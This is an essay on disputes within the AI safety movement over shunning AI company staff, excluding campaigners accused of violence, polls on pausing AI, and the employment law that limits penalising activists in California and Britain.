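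By February 2026 Elmore was running what NonZero Newsletter (2026) called a "call-out campaign", and its interview with her included a discussion of whether a particular Anthropic employee was a bad person. In an interview that Shapira introduced in *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, Elmore also criticised Yudkowsky and Shapira, neither of whom works for an AI company. If people count as complicit for being too friendly to AI company staff or too slow to condemn them, most of the field could count as complicit. PauseAI US later lost PauseAI's endorsement because of this habit.

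### Should campaigners shun people who work at AI companies?

Supporters of stigma say that people judge a danger partly by how others treat those who cause it. In their view, a campaigner doesn't sound serious when he says OpenAI may kill everyone's children and then has dinner with its engineers. They also think friendly treatment makes the work respectable. *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* argues that a company's safety teams help it recruit idealistic engineers, lobby politicians and attract customers. Some supporters want to make these jobs less prestigious, since they can't reduce the salaries, and to welcome back anyone who quits and becomes a whistleblower.

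Opponents worry about what happens when groups see each other as enemies. *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety* (2026) argues that people who expect to have to destroy a rival stop looking for agreements that would benefit both sides. This makes conflict more likely, and conflict over powerful AI could be catastrophic. Its main example is a post in which Yudkowsky told Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, that AI company leaders would discard him "like used toilet paper" if they could. Several readers replied that hostility can be one-sided, and that if a company is already endangering people, its potential victims gain nothing by pretending it isn't an opponent.

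Both sides are making claims about what would happen, and these can be tested to some extent.

Friendly ties probably make safety jobs at AI companies respectable, at least within the field. *Poll on De/Accelerating AI*, an informal poll of about 30 readers of the forum LessWrong, found fairly strong agreement that these jobs were acceptable, even at the less careful companies. The same voters thought it was fine to pay for AI but not to invest in it, so they did consider some involvement with AI wrong. The poll can't show whether friendship led them to accept safety jobs or whether they simply thought the work was useful.

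There doesn't seem to be any study of whether stigma deters people from joining AI companies. Evidence from other industries suggests that it makes recruiting more expensive. The economists Jiri Novak and Pawel Bilinski found in 2018 that executives at tobacco, alcohol and gambling companies earned more than comparable executives elsewhere, and they attributed the difference to the personal drawbacks of working in a disreputable business. Those companies still found executives, and frontier AI companies can afford to pay more than almost any other employer.

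The effect of stigma also depends on who feels it. Suppose a company has 100 researchers, and the 20 who worry about extinction have friends in the AI safety field (these numbers are invented). Their friends' disapproval makes ten of them leave, and the company replaces them with people who have no ties to the field and don't share the worry. It still has 100 researchers, but only ten now worry about extinction. If it can't find replacements, it has 90 researchers and may slow down a little. Shunning within the field is therefore likely to change who builds AI more than how fast they build it. Stigma would avoid this only if it spread to the universities, families and potential employers of the other 80.

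The evidence that hostility makes people at AI companies less willing to listen is mostly people saying what annoys them. A commenter on the enmity post said that calling AI researchers evil repels those who might otherwise reconsider the risks. An alignment researcher at OpenAI, responding to a forum discussion that compared company staff with a Nazi official, said the discussion gave them no reason to talk to people who make such comparisons. These reactions are understandable, but people often resent criticism and still think about it later.

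The companies did not become more hostile to a slowdown after Elmore's campaign. Anthropic called for a coordinated way to pause four months after her NonZero interview, and several chief executives endorsed a slower pace that September. Other events explain those decisions much better than the campaign does, so the decisions don't show that shaming worked. But they count against the prediction that a few harsh critics would stop companies from moving closer to the critics' position.

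The campaigns have not destroyed cooperation with AI company employees so far. Company employees endorsed the bill by Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, and Irreplaceable has used insiders' warnings in its campaign. Employees who never got in touch because they expected contempt are harder to count.

Max Tegmark, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, asked people to sign a 2025 statement against superintelligence. In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, he reported that an employee of a leading company wanted to sign but feared the professional consequences. An OpenAI researcher replied that nobody there would suffer for signing and offered to talk to anyone who was worried. Another reader pointed out that no single colleague could promise this for the future. Tegmark suggested that nervous employees pledge to sign only if, say, ten others from their company did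 too, so that nobody would have to go first. Campaigners who want defectors would do better to make speaking out less frightening in this way than to add social punishment to the professional risk that some employees already fear.

Tegmark's post also shows how quickly this argument becomes one about loyalty. In it, he divided the field into people who want to race to superintelligence safely and people who don't want to race. Many readers agreed that the disagreement was real but disliked being asked which side they were on. One PauseAI member said they could easily imagine having weighed the trade-offs differently and ended up at Anthropic, and wanted to cooperate with people who had.

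### The safety researchers inside

Campaigners disagree most about whether to shun people who work on safety inside AI companies, and shunning is hardest to justify for this group. If they all left, the companies would probably continue with less careful staff. Insiders can also see problems before anyone else, and Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger could speak with authority because they knew Anthropic from the inside.

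The case against safety jobs at AI companies is that the work often helps those companies build stronger products. *What just happened?* (2026) argues that alignment researchers played a major role in advancing AI over the past decade, and that "alignment research" and "capabilities research" are no longer clearly distinct. For example, safety researchers helped develop training on human feedback to make AI do what people want, but it also made ChatGPT pleasant enough for millions of people to use. Employers can also assign staff to work they didn't sign up for.

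This is a serious objection to the excuse "I only work on safety". It is also a problem for anyone who wants to shun capabilities researchers but spare safety researchers, because they would need a clear line between the two. Safety researchers don't escape the objection by leaving the company, since companies can use research published by outsiders.

In 2023, *Please don’t criticize EAs who “sell out” to OpenAI and Anthropic* asked people to stop criticising safety staff, after its writer overheard someone at a party teasing a friend about their job. This was too protective, because someone who takes a large salary from a company they think could kill everyone should expect to be asked why. It is more useful to ask them specific questions, such as what work they would refuse to do, whether they could publish a bad result and what would make them resign. Friends could then hold them to good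 answers, and ending the friendship removes one of the few people who might. Nobody is obliged to stay friends with someone whose work horrifies them, but there is very little evidence that shunning people slows AI development.

### What does the field think of a pause?

Many people in the field like the idea of a pause, judging from a few small polls. By August 2025, 39 people had voted in *Polls on De/Accelerating AI* on the Effective Altruism Forum. About 13% wanted nobody ever to build AGI, 26% wanted a pause now and 21% wanted one if AI crossed some threshold. Another 31% preferred other regulation, and 5% (two people) wanted to speed up. Voters in a LessWrong poll also leaned towards a global pause now or soon, but strongly opposed never building AGI. Anyone could choose to vote, so people with strong views on pausing were probably overrepresented.

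In February 2026, a larger survey, *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, polled 59 leaders in the field who were attending an invitation-only summit on existential risk. Their median estimate of the chance that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose power by 2100 was 25%. Asked to choose up to three areas that most needed significantly more resources, they favoured advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States. Technical safety research came tenth out of 14, with 15% choosing it.

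This result is striking for a field that had relied on research and private meetings, and it came three months after Kirchner's disappearance. But "advocacy" could mean lobbying ministers or marching. The survey didn't offer a pause as an option, although one respondent wanted to add it and give it "much more". One critic of the survey estimated that the people invited represented perhaps 30% of thinking about AI safety. Another listed five groups, including PauseAI, whose sharpest critics of the consensus should attend. An attendee thought that only about half of those groups had decent representation.

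None of these polls included a question on whether protest helps or harms the field, or whether Stop AI and PauseAI had changed anyone's mind about it. The campaigners' example might have contributed to the leaders' new interest in advocacy, but that interest could equally reflect ControlAI's success with politicians, or frustration with how little working from the inside had achieved. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, had long treated persuading the public as a distraction. Its president, Nate Soares, spoke at the Stop the AI Race protest in San Francisco in March 2026, so at least one of the field's oldest organisations now sees protest as respectable.

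### Reputation, recruits, money and access

Public support for a pause looks much the same before and after the two cases. In Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025), 67% of 1,509 American adults favoured a temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until there were stronger regulations. In September 2026, five months after the attack on Sam Altman's home, 68% of more than 1,300 likely voters backed the Sanders and Casar bill in a Data for Progress poll that Common Dreams reported. The questions and samples were different, so this comparison could miss a modest rise or fall. Neither poll measured support for the campaigners themselves.

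The attack made a gap between the field and the public more visible. Transformer found that people who followed AI closely were quick to condemn the attack, while many ordinary social media users joked about it or cheered. If those comments were typical, the field had more reason to fear losing the respect of officials and company staff than that of the public. Its organisations were nervous about this before Kirchner disappeared. Earlier in 2025, the Center for AI Safety parted ways with a new head of public engagement within weeks, over old remarks about burning down AI labs.

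The only broad evidence on recruitment is encouraging but vague. The head of CeSIA wrote in mid-2026 that applications to AI safety training programmes had multiplied many times over. Nobody has published figures comparing applications before and after either case, and a rise driven by growing fear of AI could easily hide any loss caused by the protests. Leaders at the February summit broadly agreed that the field's main constraint was talent, not money, but in their published comments none of them mentions campaigners putting anyone off.

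Campaign groups have long found it hard to raise money from the field's main donors. Alfour said potential funders kept asking why ControlAI didn't do something "less problematic", and Elmore has said grantmakers turned her down because they disliked protests. Staff at Open Philanthropy have denied that it requires grantees to agree with it, saying it has funded hundreds of people who disagree with it on major questions. It is unclear from these accounts how much the groups' tactics affected funding decisions. Coefficient Giving itself encourages other donors to enter the field, and says many of its top grantees want only a minority of their funding to come from any single source.

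These complaints began before November 2025, so the alleged violence can't have caused the problem, though it may have made it worse. There is no public report of a funder withdrawing a grant because of Kirchner or Moreno-Gama. In mid-2026 the head of CeSIA was still complaining that donors treated a second organisation with the same message as redundant, even though politicians usually need to hear a message several times. The clearest sign of campaigners damaging their own funding is a single reply to Elmore's farewell, in which a person who had given PauseAI $30,000, partly because of her earlier writing, told her that writing off people like them wasn't a good idea.

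Access to policymakers has grown from a very low level. According to the head of CeSIA, senior European Commission officials held 97 meetings about AI in 2023, of which 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. Protest can hardly explain that imbalance, because PauseAI was just starting. By mid-2026, 40 members of the US Congress had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023. In Britain, dozens of MPs and peers backed the bill that ControlAI had drafted, five months after the April attack.

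ControlAI doesn't hold protests, so its success doesn't prove that protesters are still welcome. A few people have spoken at protests and also had access to politicians. Soares spoke at the San Francisco protest a month after meeting Sanders, who still went on to propose his ban. Another speaker at that protest had already appeared twice before Canada's parliament that year, according to *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history*. Both were established figures with their own credentials. Being photographed at a protest might matter more for an unknown volunteer or a junior researcher, but nobody has collected evidence on this.

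## Which conduct, if any, should bar a campaigner from AI work?

The day after OpenAI's November 2025 lockdown, Jacobine (2025) posted *OpenAI Locks Down San Francisco Offices Following Alleged Threat From Activist* on the Effective Altruism Forum, along with Stop AI's public statement about Sam Kirchner. Stop AI had told Kirchner that, as far as it knew, he hadn't "yet crossed a line you can't come back from". A commenter using the name Jason replied that "his time working on AI issues in any capacity has to be over".

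Jason's comment scored 60 points, and no other comment scored more than 11. Some of its votes may have been for its other half, which criticised Stop AI for ending on a slogan. A user called dirk replied that Stop AI presumably meant Kirchner "hadn't actually harmed someone in real life yet". That can't be quite right if Matthew Hall's account of being punched is true. Two weeks later Jacobine regretted that Stop AI didn't seem to share Jason's view.

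In a separate comment, Tobias Häberli thought Stop AI's statement might be fine, because Kirchner may have had a breakdown, but wanted the group to think hard about its own part in what happened. Häberli quoted Remmelt Ellen, the Stop AI adviser, who had asked the organisers to change the statement and wanted people to treat the episode as a mental health crisis. Ellen said that Kirchner had often panicked in the months before, and that his colleagues had given him a stern talk and agreed that he should give up his early position of influence. So Stop AI had already tried a milder form of exclusion before the alleged assault.

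Jason's sentence is hard to put into practice. Kirchner had worked as a delivery driver and an electrical technician, and his work on AI consisted of organising protests for a group that had just expelled him. Nobody could stop him from starting another group or writing a blog. Excluding him "in any capacity" would require dozens of organisations to decide separately what, if anything, to refuse him, on what evidence and for how long. Jason was mostly right about the near future, but the evidence doesn't support a lifelong ban from the whole subject. There is no good case for excluding most other campaigners from anything except the group or event whose rules they broke.

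### Who excludes, and from what?

The more of a person's opportunities an organisation controls, the better its reasons for refusing them should be. A campaign group can be strict about its members, because it lends them its name and they can easily join or start another group. An employer's refusal does more harm, because it takes away someone's income. A major funder's refusal can do more harm still, because the AI safety field has few large donors. If the biggest won't support someone, several possible employers may be unable to afford to hire them.

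Conferences and forums have narrower responsibilities, which don't include deciding whether someone deserves a career. A conference has to keep the people in the room safe and let speakers finish, and a forum's moderators have to keep discussion usable.

The role matters as much as the organisation. Someone with a history of breaking into offices should probably not manage an AI company's building passes, but could edit a newsletter without putting anyone at risk. Someone who once joked about burning down a laboratory might be a good programmer but a terrible spokesperson. A ban on work "in any capacity" treats these roles alike, although almost no conduct is equally relevant to all of them.

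### The case for exclusion

Safety is the best reason to exclude anyone. In November 2025, OpenAI's staff had to hide their badges when they left the building, and Hall had to go to hospital. People can't do good work while wondering whether a colleague will hit them. Safety also justifies exclusion without settling who is to blame. The philosopher P. F. Strawson pointed out in "Freedom and Resentment" (1962) that people normally resent those who wrong them, but partly suspend that resentment when the person is seriously ill, and think about how to manage or treat the problem. If Kirchner was having a breakdown, as Ellen believed, he may deserve sympathy more than anger, but it would still have been reasonable to keep him away from Hall and OpenAI.

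Deterrence is a weaker reason. The criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded in a 2013 review that the likelihood of getting caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. A forum rule that moderators enforce every time is therefore likely to deter more people than a lifelong ban that hardly anyone receives. The threat of losing a career also works best on people who expect to have one. It might stop a doctoral student from chaining a door, but Kirchner said criminal records didn't matter if everyone would soon be dead.

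Exclusion can protect trust between organisations and among colleagues. Outside testers need AI companies to let them examine unreleased models, and a company could reasonably hesitate if one of the testers had recently called for attacks on its staff. Colleagues have to share passwords, addresses and travel plans. This argument is serious but applies to fairly few jobs.

Organisations also exclude people to protect their own reputations. Politicians and reporters already confuse the campaign groups with each other, so a threat by one member can harm people who have never met them. But this argument is easy to abuse, because reputation depends on what outsiders believe, true or not. If a newspaper wrongly called a peaceful volunteer an extremist, an organisation that cared only about its image would drop them. An organisation should therefore consider its reputation only after deciding that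 the person did something wrong.

### The case against

Neither Kirchner nor Daniel Moreno-Gama has a known conviction for violence. An organisation doesn't have to wait for a verdict, since barring someone from a conference is much less severe than sending them to prison. But it should treat a decision based on allegations as provisional and say so. If it announces that someone is dangerous and later learns that the witness was wrong, it can't easily undo the damage.

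Guilt by association is a greater danger for most campaigners. According to PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), some online commentators called the suspect a "PauseAI activist". His only known tie to the group was a few dozen messages on its public server, which people can use without meeting each other. PauseAI US once ran a protest with Kirchner, so a rule against anyone who had ever organised with him would exclude Holly Elmore, who threw him out.

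Researchers on extremism warn against this kind of reasoning. An analysis from Australia's Lowy Institute describes PauseAI and Stop AI as expressions of "genuine public concern, not extremism" that don't necessarily lead to radicalisation. In *A Silent Escalation*, Lubrano (2026) covers attacks on data centres and the firebombing of Altman's house, but also warns against treating legitimate worries about technology as a security problem. Banning peaceful campaigners from AI work might even provoke the violence that the ban was meant to prevent.

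The field would also lose skilled people if employers excluded campaigners. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK is an AI safety researcher. *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco* (Katsuyama, 2026) reports that AI researchers were among those protesting at the company's headquarters when its shares began trading on November 19, 2026. Some people with the skills to test dangerous models will conclude that nobody should build them. If employers screened out everyone who reached that conclusion, they would be left with researchers who are less worried about what they are testing.

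Isolation might also raise the risk from someone who is already unstable. In experiments published in 2001, the psychologist Jean Twenge and colleagues made some students believe that nobody in their group wanted to work with them. Those students were more willing than others to blast a stranger with unpleasant noise. This is only modest evidence, because blasting noise in a laboratory is very different from attacking an office. But it is consistent with the warning from school safety experts that a threat doesn't end when the person is removed. A group that expels a troubled member should make sure somebody he trusts stays in touch with him.

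A permanent ban also leaves a person with nothing to gain from behaving better. Stop AI told Kirchner that he could still come back, whereas Jason's message, if Kirchner ever read it, gave him no reason to restrain himself.

### Blame, punishment and forgiveness

Much of the disagreement in the forum thread comes from treating several different responses to Kirchner's conduct as one. T. M. Scanlon argues in *Moral Dimensions* (2008) that to blame someone is to conclude that their conduct has damaged your relationship with them, and to treat them differently as a result. You might stop confiding in a friend who repeats your secrets, for example. On this view, Hall had far more to withdraw from Kirchner than a stranger on the forum, who had very little. A stranger can still judge that Kirchner behaved badly, but that doesn't give them a say over his future jobs.

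John Stuart Mill made a related distinction in *On Liberty* (1859). He thought that others were free to avoid the company of people whose faults mainly harm themselves, "though not to parade the avoidance". An organisation that quietly declines to work with someone is choosing its company, but if it urges every other organisation to do the same, it is trying to punish them. The philosopher Linda Radzik, who calls this social punishment in a 2020 book, thinks ordinary people can be justified in punishing wrongdoers informally, but worries about keeping the punishment proportionate. With no judge to add up the total, 20 organisations could each impose a penalty that seems moderate and together end a person's career, though none of them may have thought the conduct deserved that.

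If an employer quietly excludes someone and never tells them why, they can't correct a mistake. An organisation can avoid both this problem and the problem with public exclusion by giving its reasons to the person and to anyone who needs a warning, without publishing them.

Forgiveness is mainly up to the people who were wronged. In *Forgiveness and Mercy* (1988), written with Jean Hampton, Jeffrie Murphy describes forgiving as overcoming resentment for moral reasons, and points out that it is compatible with punishment. Hall could therefore forgive Kirchner and still not want him back in the group. A conference organiser can't forgive him on Hall's behalf, but can decide that he no longer poses a risk.

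In a 2001 paper, Pamela Hieronymi argues that an unacknowledged wrong remains as a kind of claim that the victim may be treated that way, and that a sincere apology withdraws the claim. Kirchner vanished before making the public admission that Stop AI says he had promised, which is one reason his case remains unsettled.

The criminologist John Braithwaite applied similar ideas to whole communities in *Crime, Shame and Reintegration* (1989). He argued that communities reduce crime when they condemn the act and then let the person back in, and increase it when they treat the person as permanently bad, because outcasts find each other. Studies of his theory have had mixed results, but this movement has a small example consistent with it. PauseAI US expelled Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter because they wanted to break the law, and they founded a group that broke it. Elmore was entitled to enforce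 her rules, and the example shows only that an organisation shouldn't expect people to stop because it expelled them.

Research on reoffending gives a rough idea of how long suspicion should last. Alfred Blumstein and Kiminori Nakamura (2009) followed people in New York State after a first arrest and measured how long it took for their risk of another arrest to fall to that of other people their age. For those first arrested at 18 and not arrested again in the meantime, this took on average a little over four years after an arrest for aggravated assault and almost eight after one for robbery. These averages don't show when any one person becomes safe, but they are hard to reconcile with a rule that one assault should count against someone for ever.

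### What organisations have actually done

The best-documented case of someone losing an AI safety job over talk of violence is John Sherman's. Sherman, who had won a Peabody Award for journalism, started a podcast about extinction from AI in late 2023. In May 2025 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, hired him as director of public engagement and national spokesperson. In *John Sherman Joins CAIS as Director of Public Engagement*, the center praised him for building an audience of more than 150,000 YouTube subscribers and quoted him as saying, "It's time to get loud."

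The Center soon parted ways with Sherman. Transformer reported that he had previously called burning down AI labs the "proper reaction" to the risks. On the Effective Altruism Forum, dirk described the remark instead as a prediction that members of the public would try to destroy the labs if they understood the danger. Approving of arson is morally very different from predicting it, so a fair decision would depend on the full recording, including what he said just before and after the remark.

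Readers of the forum disagreed about the Center's decision. One commenter, dirk, thought the Center had given in to a pressure campaign when it should have cared about the truth. Another thought that people needed to say things like this, but perhaps at a different organisation, because an advocacy group has to build alliances. A third warned that a public speaker addresses everyone who is listening, including people who are unwell and already inclined to violence. Four days later, when Kirchner was in the news, that commenter added a note calling the warning more prescient than they could have realised. An opponent replied that Sherman's words came nowhere near the American legal definition of incitement. That is a good argument against prosecuting him, but an employer can expect more of its national spokesperson than obeying the law.

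The Center had good grounds for removing Sherman from that particular job, but it handled the matter badly. It hired him because of his podcast, so it should have checked the podcast before making him its public face. As one commenter put it, if it was going to fire him for that, "maybe just don't hire him". Its explanation was also so vague that a reader rereading it couldn't tell whether the Center had bowed to pressure or found something it considered a firing offence.

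Sherman kept working on AI after losing the job. By November 2025 he had launched another organisation to warn the public about extinction, and in 2026 he was a host of The AI Risk Network's weekly news show, *Warning Shots*. After Kirchner disappeared, Sherman publicly begged him not to do anything violent. According to Techdirt, he also deleted an episode in which he interviewed Kirchner and a documentary he had made with Stop AI. The Center for AI Safety (2026) eventually chose Rochelle Nadhiri, a former executive at Robinhood and Meta, to lead its public engagement. One employer decided that Sherman was wrong for one role, and others remained free to work with him. Exclusion for something a person has said should usually go no further than this.

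Each removal of Stop AI's founders was also one group's decision, and the reasons differed. Elmore told Goldman that PauseAI US removed them over tactics, not violence. Stop AI later expelled Kirchner over the alleged assault. It says it also removed Reichstadter in 2025, but it hasn't publicly explained why. A one-line explanation would have been fairer to him, because Stop AI announced both removals in the same post, just after the attack on Altman's home, and readers could easily assume the reasons were similar.

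There is no documented general blacklist of campaigners, but some may still be denied a fair hearing. Employers and funders seldom explain why they turn someone down, so a campaigner who loses a job or grant because of a protest may never find out. An unwritten agreement among a few hiring managers could have much the same effect as a blacklist.

### Five cases

The arguments give different answers for different conduct. The table sets out what each kind of organisation could reasonably do.

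| Conduct | Campaign group | Employer or funder | Event or forum | How long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marches lawfully | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Not applicable |
| Blocks a door without violence | Can expel if its rules forbid law-breaking | An AI company can refuse access to its site; others have little reason to act | Nothing | Until the person credibly promises not to repeat it |
| Insults a speaker | Can take away public roles | Nothing for a single outburst | Can remove the person at once and suspend them | Months, or until an apology |
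| Endorses violence | Should expel | Should refuse public roles and work near likely targets | Should remove the statement and suspend the person | Until a clear retraction that later conduct supports |
| Faces credible accusations of assault and threats | Should suspend at once | Should refuse any role near the accuser or likely targets | Should keep the person away | Until an independent review, and then according to its findings |

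**The lawful marcher** should face no penalty anywhere, even at an AI company whose main business they want to stop. Many of these companies' own staff want the whole industry to slow down. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist signed the July 2026 letter about pacing AI. Marching for a ban goes further than signing that letter, so a company can fairly ask applicants whether they would do the work and keep its secrets. If they say yes, it should disregard the march. A few jobs, such as advising a government on which companies to license, may require people to stay out of public campaigns, but that rule should apply equally to those who campaign for faster development.

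Employers should treat a hunger striker on a public pavement the same way. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) reports that Elliot Callender, aged 22, had been on hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters for ten days by December 2, 2026. People who know a striker should worry about his health, but an employer who hears about the fast years later has no reason to hold it against him.

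**Nonviolent blockaders** have broken the law, and PauseAI can expel them because its members agree to obey the law. An AI company can also keep out someone who has chained its doors, and a judge barred Reichstadter from OpenAI's premises after an earlier arrest. Other employers have much less reason to care. Wynd Kaufmyn, for example, acted openly and hurt nobody, and her conviction is very weak evidence of whether she would be a good researcher or colleague.

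She also isn't sorry. "I'm not the one who should be in jail," she said, according to ynet. Remorse would matter if she had wronged a particular person who was waiting for an apology, but to an employer it matters only as evidence of what she would do next. A safety organisation that tests OpenAI's models could reasonably ask her not to blockade OpenAI during her employment, but it would have no reason to ask her to say she had been wrong.

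More cases like Kaufmyn's are likely. *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (Pho, 2026) reports that police arrested demonstrators at Anthropic's headquarters on the day the company went public. An arrest shows only that police suspected someone of an offence, so it should count for even less than her conviction.

**Insulting a speaker** usually disrupts the conversation more than it harms the speaker. When a Stop AI protester interrupted Neil Buddy Shah's conference talk to call him a murderer, the organisers were entitled to remove the protester and could have refused them a ticket for the following year. A grant committee that heard about it later should disregard it, unless the job involved working with Shah. Repeated abuse should be treated differently, because someone who follows a speaker from event to event or posts their address is beginning to threaten them.

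A person who has been insulted shouldn't decide the penalty alone. Stop AI's social media account called Oliver Habryka a "pro-extinction murderer", according to Techdirt. Habryka runs the organisation behind LessWrong, a forum where campaigners and their critics argue, so he has power over who can post there. If the person who wrote the insult applied for an account, someone other than Habryka should handle the application. Moderators should apply the same rule to researchers who insult protesters.

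**People who have endorsed violence** are the hardest to judge, because people disagree about what counts as an endorsement. In his 2024 post about AI developers getting a bullet through the head, Reichstadter described killing as a reasonable precaution, though he didn't ask anyone to shoot. A group committed to nonviolence should have demanded a retraction immediately and removed him from leadership if he refused. An AI company would be right to keep him off its premises while he stood by the remark.

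Predicting violence is not the same as endorsing it, and neither is supporting governments' use of force under law. In a 2023 essay for *Time*, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that countries enforcing an international ban should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. This alarms many people, but he wasn't inviting readers to attack anything themselves, and all laws ultimately depend on governments being willing to use force. If employers counted such views as endorsing violence, they would also have to reject most people who support having an army.

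An old remark should matter less if the speaker has withdrawn it. Sherman publicly pleaded with Kirchner, warning that violence would fail and harm the movement, and that plea is better evidence of his views than one sentence from an earlier podcast. The Center wouldn't have to make him its spokesperson again, but anyone else should count the plea in his favour.

A person credibly accused of assault and threats should immediately be kept away from the people at risk. An accusation is credible if it comes from someone who was there, gives details others can check, and fits the other evidence. Hall's account meets this standard because it is supported by his hospital papers and Stop AI's statement that Kirchner accepted responsibility. However, nobody else is known to have seen the punches, and Kirchner hasn't given his side.

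That evidence was enough for Stop AI to expel him and for AI companies to bar him from their buildings. Any AI safety organisation would also be justified in refusing to hire him today. If he reappears, someone with no stake in the dispute should hear from both men and assess whether he is still dangerous. If the review confirmed the worst reports, including the threat to murder OpenAI staff, it would be reasonable to bar him permanently from leading campaigns and entering AI companies' offices.

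Even then, a bar on AI work "in any capacity" would be too broad. Suppose that in ten years he has been well for a long time, has apologised to Hall and wants to translate AI safety papers from home. No employer would owe him the job, but it's hard to say whom refusing him would protect. If the review cleared him, organisations that had shared a warning about him would have a duty to pass on the correction.

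### Why screening campaigners would fail

These cases all start with something a particular person did. Some employers might prefer to identify dangerous people before they act, by searching every campaigner's posts or giving applicants a psychological test. These employers would get a large number of false alarms, as forum moderators do, even if their screening were far more accurate than any real method is likely to be.

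Suppose one campaigner in 1,000 is dangerous, and a test catches 90% of dangerous people but wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. Among 1,000 campaigners, the test would flag about 50 of the 999 harmless people and have a 90% chance of catching the dangerous one. If employers turned away everyone it flagged, each person they rejected would have less than a 2% chance of being dangerous.

The next table compares this with two better ways to use the same imaginary test. The numbers are averages, so 0.9 of a person means a 90% chance of catching one.

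| Who takes the test | Dangerous people flagged | Harmless people flagged | Chance that a flagged person is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 campaigners, 1 of them dangerous | 0.9 | 50 | About 2% |
| The people flagged in the first row, tested again | 0.8 | 2.5 | About 24% |
| 1,000 people with specific evidence against them, 100 of them dangerous | 90 | 45 | About 67% |

A second test helps a lot, but only if its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's. Two tests that both react to angry posts about extinction would wrongly flag many of the same people. It helps more to test only people against whom there is already specific evidence, such as a witness's account of an assault. In the third row, one person in ten is dangerous, and when the same test flags someone, it is right about two times in three. Attending a march isn't evidence of this kind, because nearly everyone who marches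 is harmless.

Whether a 2% chance justifies a refusal depends on what is at stake. Refusing everyone flagged in the first row does more good than harm only if keeping out one dangerous person does at least 55 times as much good as turning away a harmless one does harm (50 divided by 0.9). That might be true of a job guarding the files that contain a frontier model, where one saboteur could do enormous damage. It is very unlikely to be true of a conference ticket, and an organiser worried about violence can check bags at the door instead.

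The calculation also assumes that a refusal prevents the harm. Most people who want to attack a company don't need a job or a grant to do it. There is no report, for example, that Moreno-Gama had ever applied for a job in AI. If a refusal prevents the harm only one time in ten, the ratio rises from 55 to about 555.

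## What do the law and other professions say about excluding activists?

In California and Britain, an AI company has little right to punish someone for a belief or for joining a lawful march. It has more freedom if a court has convicted her of blocking a door, and very few limits if she has threatened its staff. These rules mostly cover jobs, so funders, conferences and volunteer groups have much more freedom to turn people away.

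### What an employer may hold against someone

California employers can usually reject or fire people for any reason except those the law forbids, which include politics. Employers may not make a rule "forbidding or preventing employees from engaging or participating in politics" or try to control employees' political affiliations, according to Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1101* (1937). The next section, in Justia's *CA Labor Code § 1102* (1937), forbids employers to threaten employees with dismissal to make them take up or give up a political activity. A company rule against joining PauseAI would very likely break the first section, and telling an engineer to stop marching or lose her job would break the second.

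Both sections mention only employees, so it is less certain that they protect rejected applicants. But the California Supreme Court interpreted them broadly in *Gay Law Students Association v. Pacific Telephone and Telegraph* (1979), where a company was accused of discriminating against gay people in hiring, firing and promotion. The court held that political activity includes promoting a cause, so the protection isn't limited to parties and elections.

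An employer can still discipline someone who skips work to protest, or whose politics significantly disrupt its business, according to Legal Aid at Work's *Your Workplace Rights as a Political Protester*. The second exception matters here because some campaigners want to disrupt AI companies. An engineer disrupts her employer's business if she helps to block its lobby, but not if she marches for a treaty on her day off.

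Britain approaches the question through belief. The *Equality Act 2010* protects "any religious or philosophical belief", for applicants as well as employees. To decide what counts as philosophical, tribunals use a test from *Grainger v Nicholson*, a 2009 case. Tim Nicholson said that Grainger, a property company, had dismissed him because he believed the world had to cut carbon emissions urgently to avoid catastrophe. UK Human Rights Blog's *The Grainger case* (2010) sets out the five conditions:

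1. The person genuinely holds the belief.
2. It is more than a view the person has formed from whatever evidence exists at the moment.
3. It concerns a weighty and substantial aspect of human life and behaviour.
4. It has a certain level of cogency, seriousness, cohesion and importance.
5. It is worthy of respect in a democratic society, compatible with human dignity and consistent with other people's fundamental rights.

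Human extinction is clearly a weighty enough subject, so a campaigner is most likely to fail on the second condition. People in the AI safety field often give their fears as probabilities and promise to revise them when the evidence changes. This is good practice, but it makes their fears sound like views based on current evidence. A campaigner would do better to rely on a moral conviction, such as that nobody may risk everyone's life without asking them. She could also show that she lives by it, as Nicholson did by describing how his belief affected his home, travel and food. No tribunal appears to have ruled on a belief about extinction from AI, but it would help her that the appeal tribunal in Nicholson's case accepted that a philosophical belief can rest on science.

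The Act also protects people who lack a belief. An AI safety charity that rejected a good accountant for not fearing extinction could therefore face the same kind of claim as an AI company that rejected one for fearing it.

In *Kristie Higgs v Farmor's School* (2025), the Court of Appeal held that dismissing someone only for expressing a protected belief is unlawful. Higgs, a school employee, had reposted Facebook messages against teaching children about gender fluidity and same-sex marriage, and the school dismissed her after one parent complained. The court said an employer may act if it can justifiably object to how an employee expressed a belief, but its response has to be proportionate.

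The school failed that test because Higgs had worked there for six years without complaint, there was no reason to think she would treat gay or trans pupils differently, and few people could see her posts. The court thought she had been unwise, but that the school was not entitled to dismiss her. An AI company would be in a similar position if it dismissed an employee for posting that frontier AI might kill everyone, assuming that belief passed the Grainger test. It would have a better case if the employee had called named colleagues murderers, though it might still have to give a warning first.

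Employers have more freedom to reject activists who have criminal convictions. California's Fair Chance Act, in force since 2018, generally bars employers with five or more staff from asking about convictions before making a job offer, according to the City of Sacramento's guide. After making an offer, an employer can withdraw it over a conviction only if an individual assessment finds a "direct and adverse relationship" between the conviction and the specific duties of the job. That wording comes from the California Civil Rights Council's *Additional Modifications to Text of Proposed Modifications to Employment Regulations* (2023), a draft of the detailed rules.

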